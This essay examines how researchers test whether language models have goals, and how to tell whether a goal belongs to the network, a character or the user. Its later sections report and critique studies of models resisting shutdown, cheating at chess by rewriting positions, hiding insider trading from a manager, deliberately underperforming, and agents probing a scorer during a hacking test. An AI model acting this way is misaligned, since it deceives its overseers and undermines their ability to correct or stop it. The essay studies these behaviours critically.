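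Many propositions can also fit the same internal state. Suppose a state is active until the assistant completes a booking, and the assistant stops working when researchers suppress that state. The state could represent a desire for the passenger to have a seat, for the passenger to be satisfied, for the booking system to display "confirmed", or for the task to be over. If these outcomes always occur together, the log could list any of them. The researchers can rule some out by separating the outcomes, for example by making the system display "confirmed" when there is no seat. But, as with the mouse and its cheese, they can always think of finer distinctions they haven't tested.

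Beliefs and desires can also compensate for each other, as with the Friday fares in the last section, so a log could list either a false belief or a different desire and fit the same behavior. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed choosing the interpretation that makes a speaker mostly right and rational. But this again assumes competence, and the assumption may not hold for software.

A thought log can still be useful, but its entries would be hypotheses. For each one, a researcher should ask what would happen if someone changed the state it describes.

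### Telling a goal from a fact

Suppose a tester puts a language model in the middle of a grid with a red square at the top left and a blue one at the bottom right. She prompts it to reach red in some runs and blue in others. Both colours appear in every prompt, in varying order, so that a probe can't identify the target just by detecting which colour appears, or appears first. The tester then finds one internal state that seems to record where the red square is, and another that seems to record which square is the target. She edits each one and also asks the model where the red square is.

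| Edit | Where it goes if told to reach red | Where it goes if told to reach blue | Where it says red is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | top left | bottom right | top left |
| Change red's recorded position to bottom left | bottom left | bottom right | bottom left |
| Switch the recorded target to the other colour | bottom right | top left | top left |

If the first state represents a fact, editing it should change the model's answer about red, but should change its route only when it is trying to reach red. If the second represents a goal, editing it should change the destination but not the model's information about the grid. The model should also take whatever steps the new destination requires, such as fetching a key if a locked door blocks the way. This test is similar to outcome devaluation, except that the tester changes the goal directly instead of giving the system new information about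 an outcome.

The same idea works for a network that can't answer questions. In the maze, the tester would look for an edit that makes the network pass by the cheese while a probe can still read where the cheese is. The probe should read activations that the edit affects, since the edit can't change earlier ones.

In a large language model, a researcher may have to edit many layers at once, as Arghal and colleagues did, and she might then copy a finished decision to go right instead of the goal of reaching blue. To find out, she can copy the activations from a run with blue on the right into a run with blue on the left. If the model goes right, the edit has probably copied the decision. If it goes left, towards blue, the edit has copied something that works like a goal.

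## What tests of goals in language models have found

An internal state that steers a language model to a blue square in one test may not do so when the request is reworded. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this kind of instability may be the most serious reason to doubt that language models have beliefs and desires. On their account, a system needs internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act on them to have beliefs and desires. They argue that language models have the representations, but that it is still unclear whether they have the dispositions.

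Their main example of a representation comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Probes could then read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A game can start with any of four moves, and the model did just as well in games that began with a move the researchers had left out of its training. It must therefore have learned more than memorised games. However, the model had learned to produce legal moves, and a system can do that and keep track of every piece on the board without trying to win.

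Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies to the worry about instability. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. The second is that the model has a single goal, such as pleasing the user, which calls for different behaviour in different conversations. The second reply can explain almost any behaviour, because almost any answer would please somebody. To test it, a tester would have to specify in advance what would displease the user and then check that the model avoids it.

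Goldstein and Levinstein find some encouraging evidence in economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. GPT-3 offered more if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but as a responder it asked for a smaller share if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory to deal with other players. The shifts could also mean that earlier text in a conversation sways later answers, which is the instability they worry about. They suggest testing whether a model's strategy stays the same when the prompt changes. If a model is trying to win as much as it can, it should play the same way for apples as for dollars.

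### Skill and effort

When a language model fails at a task, it may be unable to do it or it may not be trying very hard. Arghal and colleagues faced this problem with their grids, where the model's moves got worse as the grids got larger. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with it by measuring a model's skill separately and then working out how much of that skill the model uses. Their score is

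(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skill − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can't see how tall the blocks are, but it can measure them as often as it likes. A single reading is typically off by about 10 per cent, or about 9 mm for a 9 cm block. Averaging nine readings reduces the typical error for that block to about 3 mm.

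Everitt and colleagues test how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task, in which it only has to estimate the height of one block, and recording its errors. They then simulate the tower task by adding similar errors to the heights of its blocks, picking the two that seem tallest and recording the true height of the tower. The average of 10,000 simulations estimates the height the model would achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in the separate task.

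Suppose three blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 16 cm on average. If the simulated towers average 17.8 cm and the model's own towers average 17.2 cm, the model's score is (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.67. A model that is worse at measuring could build equally tall towers and score 1, if 17.2 cm is the best it can do.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they only had to name the blocks for each tower, and sometimes they had to build the towers one action at a time, despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

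Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when told which ones to build, but was no better than the other models when it also had to decide which to build.

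The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which is some evidence of the stable dispositions that Goldstein and Levinstein are looking for. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence. In that test, a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through the task, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Encouragement had a modest effect. On the task with the two-block tower, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring skill allowed.

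These scores mainly measure motivation, in the terms of section 6, because they show how hard a model works at a goal that someone has given it. The strongest rival explanation is that the models were also pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. A post office clerk who has to weigh parcels accurately and keep the queue moving will weigh each parcel once, and we wouldn't say she lacks goals. A tester could check this explanation by telling the model that time and length don't matter, and seeing whether it then takes as many measurements as it does in the separate task.

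The score also depends on the model using its full ability in the separate task. If it underperforms there too, the simulation underestimates its skill and the score comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues think short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible. But they say the method needs testing on hundreds of tasks, and all of theirs involved blocks. They left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their actions.

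### Preferences between outcomes

Everitt and colleagues test only for the goal in the prompt, while *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for goals that nobody gave the model. It has models choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checks whether a single utility function fits the choices. It reports that the choices become more coherent as models become more capable, and concludes that language models are developing their own value systems.

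This is a real finding in the sense that the choices could have failed to fit a ranking. Suppose a model picks at random from every pair of outcomes on a list. With three outcomes, its choices will fit a ranking in 6 cases out of 8. In the other two they will form a circle, like the choices of the machine in section 7, which picked tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random choices will fit a ranking only about once in 10 million attempts.

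But a model's choices can be consistent for reasons unrelated to what the outcomes are. If a tester always lists the two outcomes in alphabetical order and the model always picks the first, a utility function will fit its choices perfectly. The tester has to reverse the order to expose this habit, as with the list of seats in section 1. She should also reword the outcomes, in case the model is picking the shorter sentence.

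Forcing a model to choose can also make indifference look like a preference. Someone who doesn't care whether they sit in 14A or 15A will name one if the airline insists. If a model mostly answers "no preference" when given that option, its earlier forced choices are weak evidence of a preference.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined a related method, in which researchers give language models social science surveys to find out which culture's values they share. They tested whether the apparent values belong to the model or result from the design of the evaluation, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They conclude that the surveys have significant limitations and that researchers need to check systematically whether the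 survey results are robust. Their findings don't refute *Utility Engineering*, because a utility function that fits a large number of choices is harder to produce by accident than a few survey answers, but researchers should still check whether any such utility function holds when the questions change.

When a model states a preference between described outcomes, it has only chosen between descriptions, and it may not act on that preference. People can likewise tell a pollster that they care more about the climate than about cheap holidays and then book the cheap holiday. To show that a preference directs a model's behaviour, a tester needs to give the model a chance to act on it without asking about it. For example, if an airline's rebooking assistant says it would rather passengers took the train, the tester can check whether it ever mentions trains to passengers who could take one.

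### Steady errors and scattered errors

If a model did have a goal that its developers didn't intend, we might expect its mistakes to have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and measured how much their mistakes varied. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

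Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it gets close to 1 if the mistakes are different every time and mostly cancel out.

Suppose a model has to repair a program, and two automatic tests check the repair. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and the error is the average squared distance of the two scores from 1. The table compares three imaginary models.

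| Model | How often it passes each test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first test always, second test never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | each test 90 per cent of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Models A and B pass the same number of tests, but only A's failures follow a pattern that could come from a goal, such as avoiding whatever the second test checks.

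Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. On all of these, the errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of those questions might explain this, so for some of the tasks the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were again more scattered in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

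The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, points out that a model with a tiny error, nearly all of it variance, would count as highly incoherent. Model C in the table is a mild case. It fails least often of the three but has the highest error-incoherence, because a model that is equally likely to pass every test always has an error-incoherence equal to its pass rate. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be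 perfectly coherent. One commenter compared the paper's choice of word to the practice, which McDermott had complained about fifty years earlier, of naming a technical quantity after something familiar. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended its substance. He would much rather have a model whose errors are nearly all variance, because if it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal wouldn't stay the same from one run to the next. He also argued that larger or more intelligent systems had more scattered errors in two of the three settings where the paper compares them. But neither of those two settings provides strong evidence about how a larger language model would fail. One is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous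 humans and organisations by how intelligent or how coherent they seemed. In the other, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The finding about longer reasoning is more solid, though it too has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the scatter in the errors comes from the questions and would appear whoever answered them, so we would learn less about language models from it.

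The main difficulty in applying this to goals is that neither bias nor scatter corresponds to having a goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a large bias because it has learned a wrong fact, not because it is pursuing anything. A model with a goal can also make scattered choices. Suppose the airline's assistant has learned to sell expensive seats. If it picks a different expensive seat each time, its choices will look scattered to a researcher who records seat numbers but very consistent to one who records prices. Sohl-Dickstein says that a hidden aim would show up as bias because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, but this is right only if the researcher measures that outcome.

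The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Nearly all of them had a definite right answer, and Hägele and colleagues say they don't think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing on these tasks. They warn that bias might come to dominate where training had done so. The only tasks without an agreed answer were open questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected, which is some evidence against a fixed attitude to being switched off. But for these questions, the researchers measured how much the texts differed, and people can express the same opinion in many ways.

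### Water bird

The studies that have attracted the most attention claim that language models scheme, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers wouldn't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this research has repeated the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach language to apes.

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner brought up an infant chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan for the first time she signed "water bird". People took this to mean that she could combine words to describe something new, although she might have been naming the water and then the bird. By 1978 many researchers expected we would soon be able to talk to apes.

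The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped so too. He recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, but when he reviewed the videos he saw that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Nim may have just kept signing until somebody gave him the orange. Terrace's results led to the end of funding for the research.

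Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find a similar reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model had.

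Many of the studies also lack a comparison that could show the suspicion to be wrong. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but a model that follows instructions would be expected to do the same. Another study reported that models cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 did try to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study also defined unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might just have played a bad move.

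Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control for studies in which a model gets conflicting instructions, such as to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down. A tester could create the same kind of conflict by telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as it wavers over shutting down, then sometimes ignoring the shutdown instruction is probably how it responds to conflicting instructions in general, and we don't need a desire to survive to explain it.

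Summerfield and colleagues also criticize loaded descriptions. One study found that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. They compare this conclusion to saying that a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes knows whether its own computer is indoors. Another study used "pretending" and its variants 137 times, although it is unclear what pretending means for a system that can take on any number of roles.

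The comparison with apes is limited because researchers can make many copies of a language model and change one part of the training for each, which nobody could do with Nim. This makes the faults much easier to correct. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they acknowledge that more studies now use controls and statistics. In a good example, described in section 5, researchers trained copies of o3 on opposite accounts of what their grader rewards, so a general tendency to break promises could not explain the difference between the copies.

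One example is enough to show that something can happen, which is a good reply to the complaint that these tests rely on anecdotes. In a study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model managing a portfolio of shares traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers said explicitly that they were offering an existence proof and drawing no conclusions about how often this would happen in practice. It is still useful for a company to know that its trading assistant could lie. We need further tests to find out why the model lied. It could have lied to protect its profits, to avoid being switched off, or because stories about insider trading usually continue that way.

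### Testing a motive

Resistance to shutdown is a good case for such tests because researchers have run many trials and also looked for the cause. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The evidence is therefore more than anecdotal, but the number of trials does not explain why the models interfered.

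The models' behaviour changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow the shutdown, and with where the instruction appeared. Oddly, the models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier version of this kind of test. The paper concluded from the model's written reasoning that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt was changed to state explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting shutdown.

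The change to the prompt is better evidence than the written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often used the hint, but they mentioned it in their reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. A model's stated reasons, like a person's, can therefore suggest a motive to test, but they may leave out what changed its answer.

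The table shows how a model with each of three possible motives should respond to the clearer prompt. It also lists a second change a tester could make.

| Change to the test | The model is trying to do whatever the prompt puts first | The model is trying to finish the task at any cost | The model is trying to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says that shutdown takes priority | it stops resisting | it keeps resisting | it keeps resisting |
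| The model finishes the task before the shutdown | it stops resisting | it stops resisting | it keeps resisting |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the clearer prompt fits the first motive. It doesn't completely rule out the others, since a model could have a preference for staying on that is too weak to override a clear order. The second change would help to detect such a preference, because with no task left to finish, nothing else would explain any resistance. The result also covers only one model in one setting, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5 or Grok 4 resisted.

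Motives are harder to establish after a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and not to steal the answers. The investigators' main evidence was over 70,000 messages and files written by the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis of this material to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much of it.

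## Whether a language model's goals belong to the model, its character or its user

When investigators say what an AI agent was trying to do, "the agent" could mean several things. Suppose Maria tells a travel company's agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The company's program runs a language model in a loop and keeps notes on its progress. The prompt tells the model to write as Pip, a cheerful and thrifty travel assistant. At least five things in this example could have the goal of booking the flight.

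| Candidate | In the example | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Maria | would drop the flight if a friend offered her a lift |
| Program | the loop, the notes and the model together | keeps her instruction in its notes until she has a ticket |
| Conversation | this one exchange with Maria | ends with her ticket, while other exchanges book flights to Oslo |
| Character | Pip | appears in all of the company's conversations |
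| Trained network | the language model itself | also writes the lines of a chess tutor for another company |

The answer affects how to repair a fault. If the agent keeps choosing Northair when other airlines are cheaper, the company may need to rewrite its description of Pip, delete a note or ask the developer to retrain the network.

### Playing a part

A model that has only learned to predict text continues whatever text it receives. If the text describes a helpful assistant called Pip and stops where Pip should answer, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) therefore describes the model as playing a role. On this account, the network and the procedure that picks each word make up a simulator, which has no beliefs or goals and can simulate countless characters besides Pip. Pip can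 appear to want a cheap flight, but on this account there is no hidden agent behind Pip with plans of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance, as an actor would. Suppose a player asks a model to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have chosen one at the start. They give no figures for this, and they point out that a model could avoid the problem by first writing the object down in a hidden monologue.

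Regenerating replies can also help tell a mistake from a lie. Suppose Pip says Northair is cheapest when it isn't. If Pip names a different airline each time, it is making things up. If it always names Northair, it may be using old fares, or it may be playing a dishonest salesman. A dishonest salesman has to fit his lies to what each customer knows, so the company can pose as one customer who has seen today's fares and another who hasn't. If Pip recommends Northair only to the customer who hasn't seen them, the dishonest salesman is the better explanation.

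Shanahan later wrote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that the role-play account is meant to let people use everyday psychological words about these systems "with a degree of impunity". But if Pip spends €90 from Maria's bank account, Maria loses the money even if Pip was only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between role play and the real thing starts to look moot once a system can act on the world. Section 1 defines a goal as an outcome towards which behaviour is directed, and a system that is playing a part can still have a goal in that sense. An actor who carries off a neighbour's silver while in character as a burglar is trying to steal it, unlike an actor who only plays a burglar on stage.

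Their account is also about models trained without reinforcement learning. They say such training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters, and most commercial models have had it.

### A game of conversation

*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) attributes many beliefs to language models but only one basic desire. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac had married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where Sally should go if Balzac was her favourite author and she wanted to see the town where her favourite author married. It said she should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that the model believed Balzac had married there.

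Frankish ascribes only one desire to a language model, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player has to give replies that people would find informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and an instruction such as "answer in verse" changes the rules for one session. Frankish follows Dennett's advice to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. Advising or comforting people would meet no need of the model's, so he doesn't ascribe a desire to do either. Similarly, he says that a chess computer wants only to play chess. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a lot but want almost nothing.

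On this view, the model recommends a flight to Maria because that is a good move in the game, not because it wants to save her money. The view fits a chatbot better than an agent. Frankish argues that people do more than play the chat game because their speech is connected with a vast range of other behaviour. But Pip's program also does more than talk. It pays for a ticket, checks whether the ticket has arrived and tries another site if it hasn't.

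Frankish could reply that a payment is just more text to the model. But to predict that the program will try another site, we would have to give this session of the game an extra rule, that Maria must end up with a ticket to Lisbon. That rule leads to the same predictions as a goal of getting her the ticket. Frankish himself regards two descriptions of a model's beliefs as two ways of saying the same thing when they make the same predictions.

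### Who is behind Pip

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be the character a user seems to be talking to. A data centre in Vancouver might process the user's first message and one in Virginia the second, with only the written record to connect them. Birch thinks users project a lasting companion onto this record.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against him that a character exists in the conversation that the user and the model produce together, so it can survive a change of data centre. Like Dennett, they credit something with a mind if doing so is part of the best compact way to predict what happens.

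A character can fail this test. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as the Ruthless Queen. Callum can predict the Queen's next outburst from the Queen's desire for order at court, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her ideas about the Queen. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she slips out of character and Callum stops to complain. Since Roberta's mind explains everything that the Queen's would, there is no reason to suppose that the Queen has a mind.

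By this reasoning, Pip has a mind of its own only if nobody is behind it in the way Roberta is behind the Queen. Keeling and Street argue that the user isn't behind Pip in that way. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball and names it Wilson. If his brother joined him, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next, because the ball does nothing that could correct either of them. If two of Pip's customers disagree about whether it would accept a nine-hour stopover to save €10, they can ask it to book a flight and see what it does.

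Keeling and Street also rule out the network, partly because many copies of it, or even different models, may contribute to one conversation. This reason is weak when the copies are identical. Keeling and Street argue that identical copies can carry on the same character, and by the same reasoning they could carry on the same hidden aim. For their stronger reason, they cite a 2026 paper by Marks and colleagues as early evidence that, outside user-assistant conversations, models with further training behave much like models trained only to predict text. This suggests that the network has no unified psychology apart from the assistant it portrays.

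A network could still have an aim that appears only in conversation, but with every character it plays. We could test for this by looking for the equivalent of Roberta's slips. If Pip, the chess tutor and a ghostwriter all found excuses to praise Northair, a single aim in the network would explain this better than three separate characters would.

Birch's argument matters more for companionship than for goals. He compares a change of data centre to one doctor taking over from another. The new doctor is a different person, but she can read the notes and keep trying to cure the same patient.

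### One agent per conversation

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that each conversation is an agent with its own beliefs and desires. Both are interpretationists. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein explains that beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. He thinks much of the talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of desires for the whole model. Chalmers argues similarly in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", which are tied to the thread of a conversation rather than to the model or the hardware.

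This explains why one conversation can have the goal of booking a flight to Lisbon and another the goal of booking a flight to Oslo without conflict. It also separates the conversation from the character. If Maria asks Pip to talk like a pirate, the character changes, but the conversation should still end with a ticket to Lisbon. Booking that flight is therefore a goal of the conversation more than of Pip, whose thriftiness appears in every conversation.

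The conversation's goal can also differ from Maria's. If an engineer copies the conversation just before the purchase and lets both copies run, each may buy her a ticket. Each copy has then achieved its goal, but Maria wanted only one ticket.

### The program and the puppeteer

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute desires to the whole program and compare the language model inside it to the cerebral cortex. They doubt that a model by itself has stable enough desires to be an agent.

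Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a program that keeps a record in English of its aims and observations. It uses GPT-3.5 to pick out the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and plan the next day. One inhabitant started with the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers. An interpretationist can count this aim as a goal because it unites these conversations, and someone who requires an inner representation can do so because the sentence recording the aim helped to cause them.

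To avoid ascribing desires too widely, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest adding the condition that a system has desires only if we can explain its behaviour without referring to another mind's thoughts about that behaviour. This rules out a marionette that moves as if it wanted to dance, because each movement happens as a result of the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. It also rules out characters in a novel whose author works out what each would do. They think it rules out companies too. When Microsoft sues Google, for example, a lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's action.

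Maria isn't a puppeteer, because she has no thoughts about which site the program should search or what it should do when a payment fails. She would be one if she dictated every click. It is harder to say whether the network is a puppeteer. The program repeatedly uses the network to work out what Pip should do next, much as a novelist works out what a character would do. If the network has beliefs about Pip's actions, Pip is its marionette. The program isn't the network's marionette, because the network is part of the program, as a cortex is part of a person. It is harder to defend Pip in this way, so anyone who thinks that Pip has desires has to show that the network has no such beliefs.

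If the program has desires, its life goes better when it gets Maria her ticket, according to one popular theory of wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this could be true even if the program isn't conscious, though they don't regard their arguments as conclusive.

### Minds and meanings

Cappelen and Dever defend the strongest claim about language models in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that they are complete cognitive agents. They reject two common arguments against it. One is that because a model predicts text, that is all it does. This is like concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he plays basketball. The other is that a model's mistakes are evidence that it has no mind, but children often make things up and nobody doubts that they have minds.

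Both criticisms are fair. The network can predict text while the program is trying to book a flight, and a program that books Monday by mistake may still have been trying to book Friday. But refuting these arguments provides no evidence that the program has the goal. A tester would have to point out the wrong date and see whether the program corrects it.

At the other extreme, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, "I've found you a flight for €90" has no literal meaning when Pip writes it, although Maria will understand it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that a model's outputs can be meaningful and true even though no chain of human communication connects its names to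 the things they stand for. Lederman and Mahowald's argument in section 2, about a model that invents a new name for Robespierre, also counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view.

This dispute matters less for goals than for language. A dog that brings its lead to the door has a goal, for example, even though it has no words. Similarly, even if Pip's sentences were meaningless in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense, the program could still keep searching, paying and checking until Maria has a ticket.

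### Borrowed goals

Most goals are borrowed, if a borrowed goal is one that came from somewhere else. A human travel agent who books Maria's flight got that goal from her, and a swallow that flies to Africa every autumn got its destination from natural selection. The swallow didn't choose its goal any more than Pip did. Many people would say that the software has merely borrowed Maria's goal and that only she really wants the flight, but the same reasoning would apply to the travel agent and the swallow.

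A more informative question is what happens when the source of a goal withdraws it. If Maria cancels her trip, the human travel agent stops looking for flights, whereas nobody can cancel the swallow's journey. The agent still wants her salary and a good reputation, and these goals explain why she took on the booking.

If Maria writes "never mind", Pip should stop trying to book her flight, so that goal depends on her. Pip's tendency to do what customers ask came from training, not from Maria, and remains when she changes her plans. It explains why Pip took on her goal, just as the travel agent's wish for a salary explains why she took on a customer's goal. If anything in the system has a goal of its own, this tendency is a better candidate than booking the flight.

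That suggests a standard we can test. A goal is a system's own to the extent that it keeps directing the system's behaviour after whoever supplied it stops wanting the outcome, and explains which other goals the system takes on. Some people will find this too generous, because a computer virus that keeps spreading after its author loses interest meets at least the first condition. They could also require that the system has something to lose, as in the self-maintenance accounts in section 6, or that it can reflect on its goals and endorse them. Requiring reflection would probably exclude the swallow as well.

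### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can find out what a goal depends on, even though she can't observe who owns it. To learn why Pip favours Northair, for example, she can change the instruction, the character or the network while keeping everything else the same.

| Source of the preference | Another customer's instruction | Another character | Another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's instruction | it disappears | it remains | it remains |
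| The character | it remains | it disappears | it remains, if the new network plays Pip the same way |
| The network | it remains | it remains | it disappears |

If the preference remains after all three changes, it may come from something earlier in the conversation or from the program's notes. She can then start a new conversation or delete the notes.

Shanahan and colleagues would expect the same results from most of these tests as Keeling and Street would. Both groups think a new character can bring new apparent goals, but they disagree about whether the character really has a mind, which the tests can't show. Goldstein and Lederman's view implies that two conversations with the same network can have opposite desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view implies that editing a program's notes can change its goal without changing the network. Frankish's view implies that the desire to play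 the chat game should be present whatever the instructions or character. A model that reliably spoiled its answers to promote Northair, whatever it had been told, would be evidence against his view.

The character and the network are hard to separate completely. The description "cheerful and thrifty" leaves most of Pip's character unspecified, and the network fills in the rest from its training. So a preference for Northair could be stored in the network's weights and still appear only when the network writes as Pip. Replacing either the network or the character would remove the preference, and a tester who replaced only the network would wrongly conclude that the original network shows the preference whichever character it plays.

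Some experiments have changed only the prompt or only the weights. A clearer prompt stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown (section 9), so that behaviour depended on the instruction. How often copies of o3 broke a promise depended on what they had learned about their grader (section 5). That difference came from the weights, but it could mean either that the network pursues the grader's approval or that the assistant it portrays does. To investigate this, researchers could have the copies write as a Victorian clerk who has never heard of a grader, and check whether the clerk keeps his promises equally often in each.
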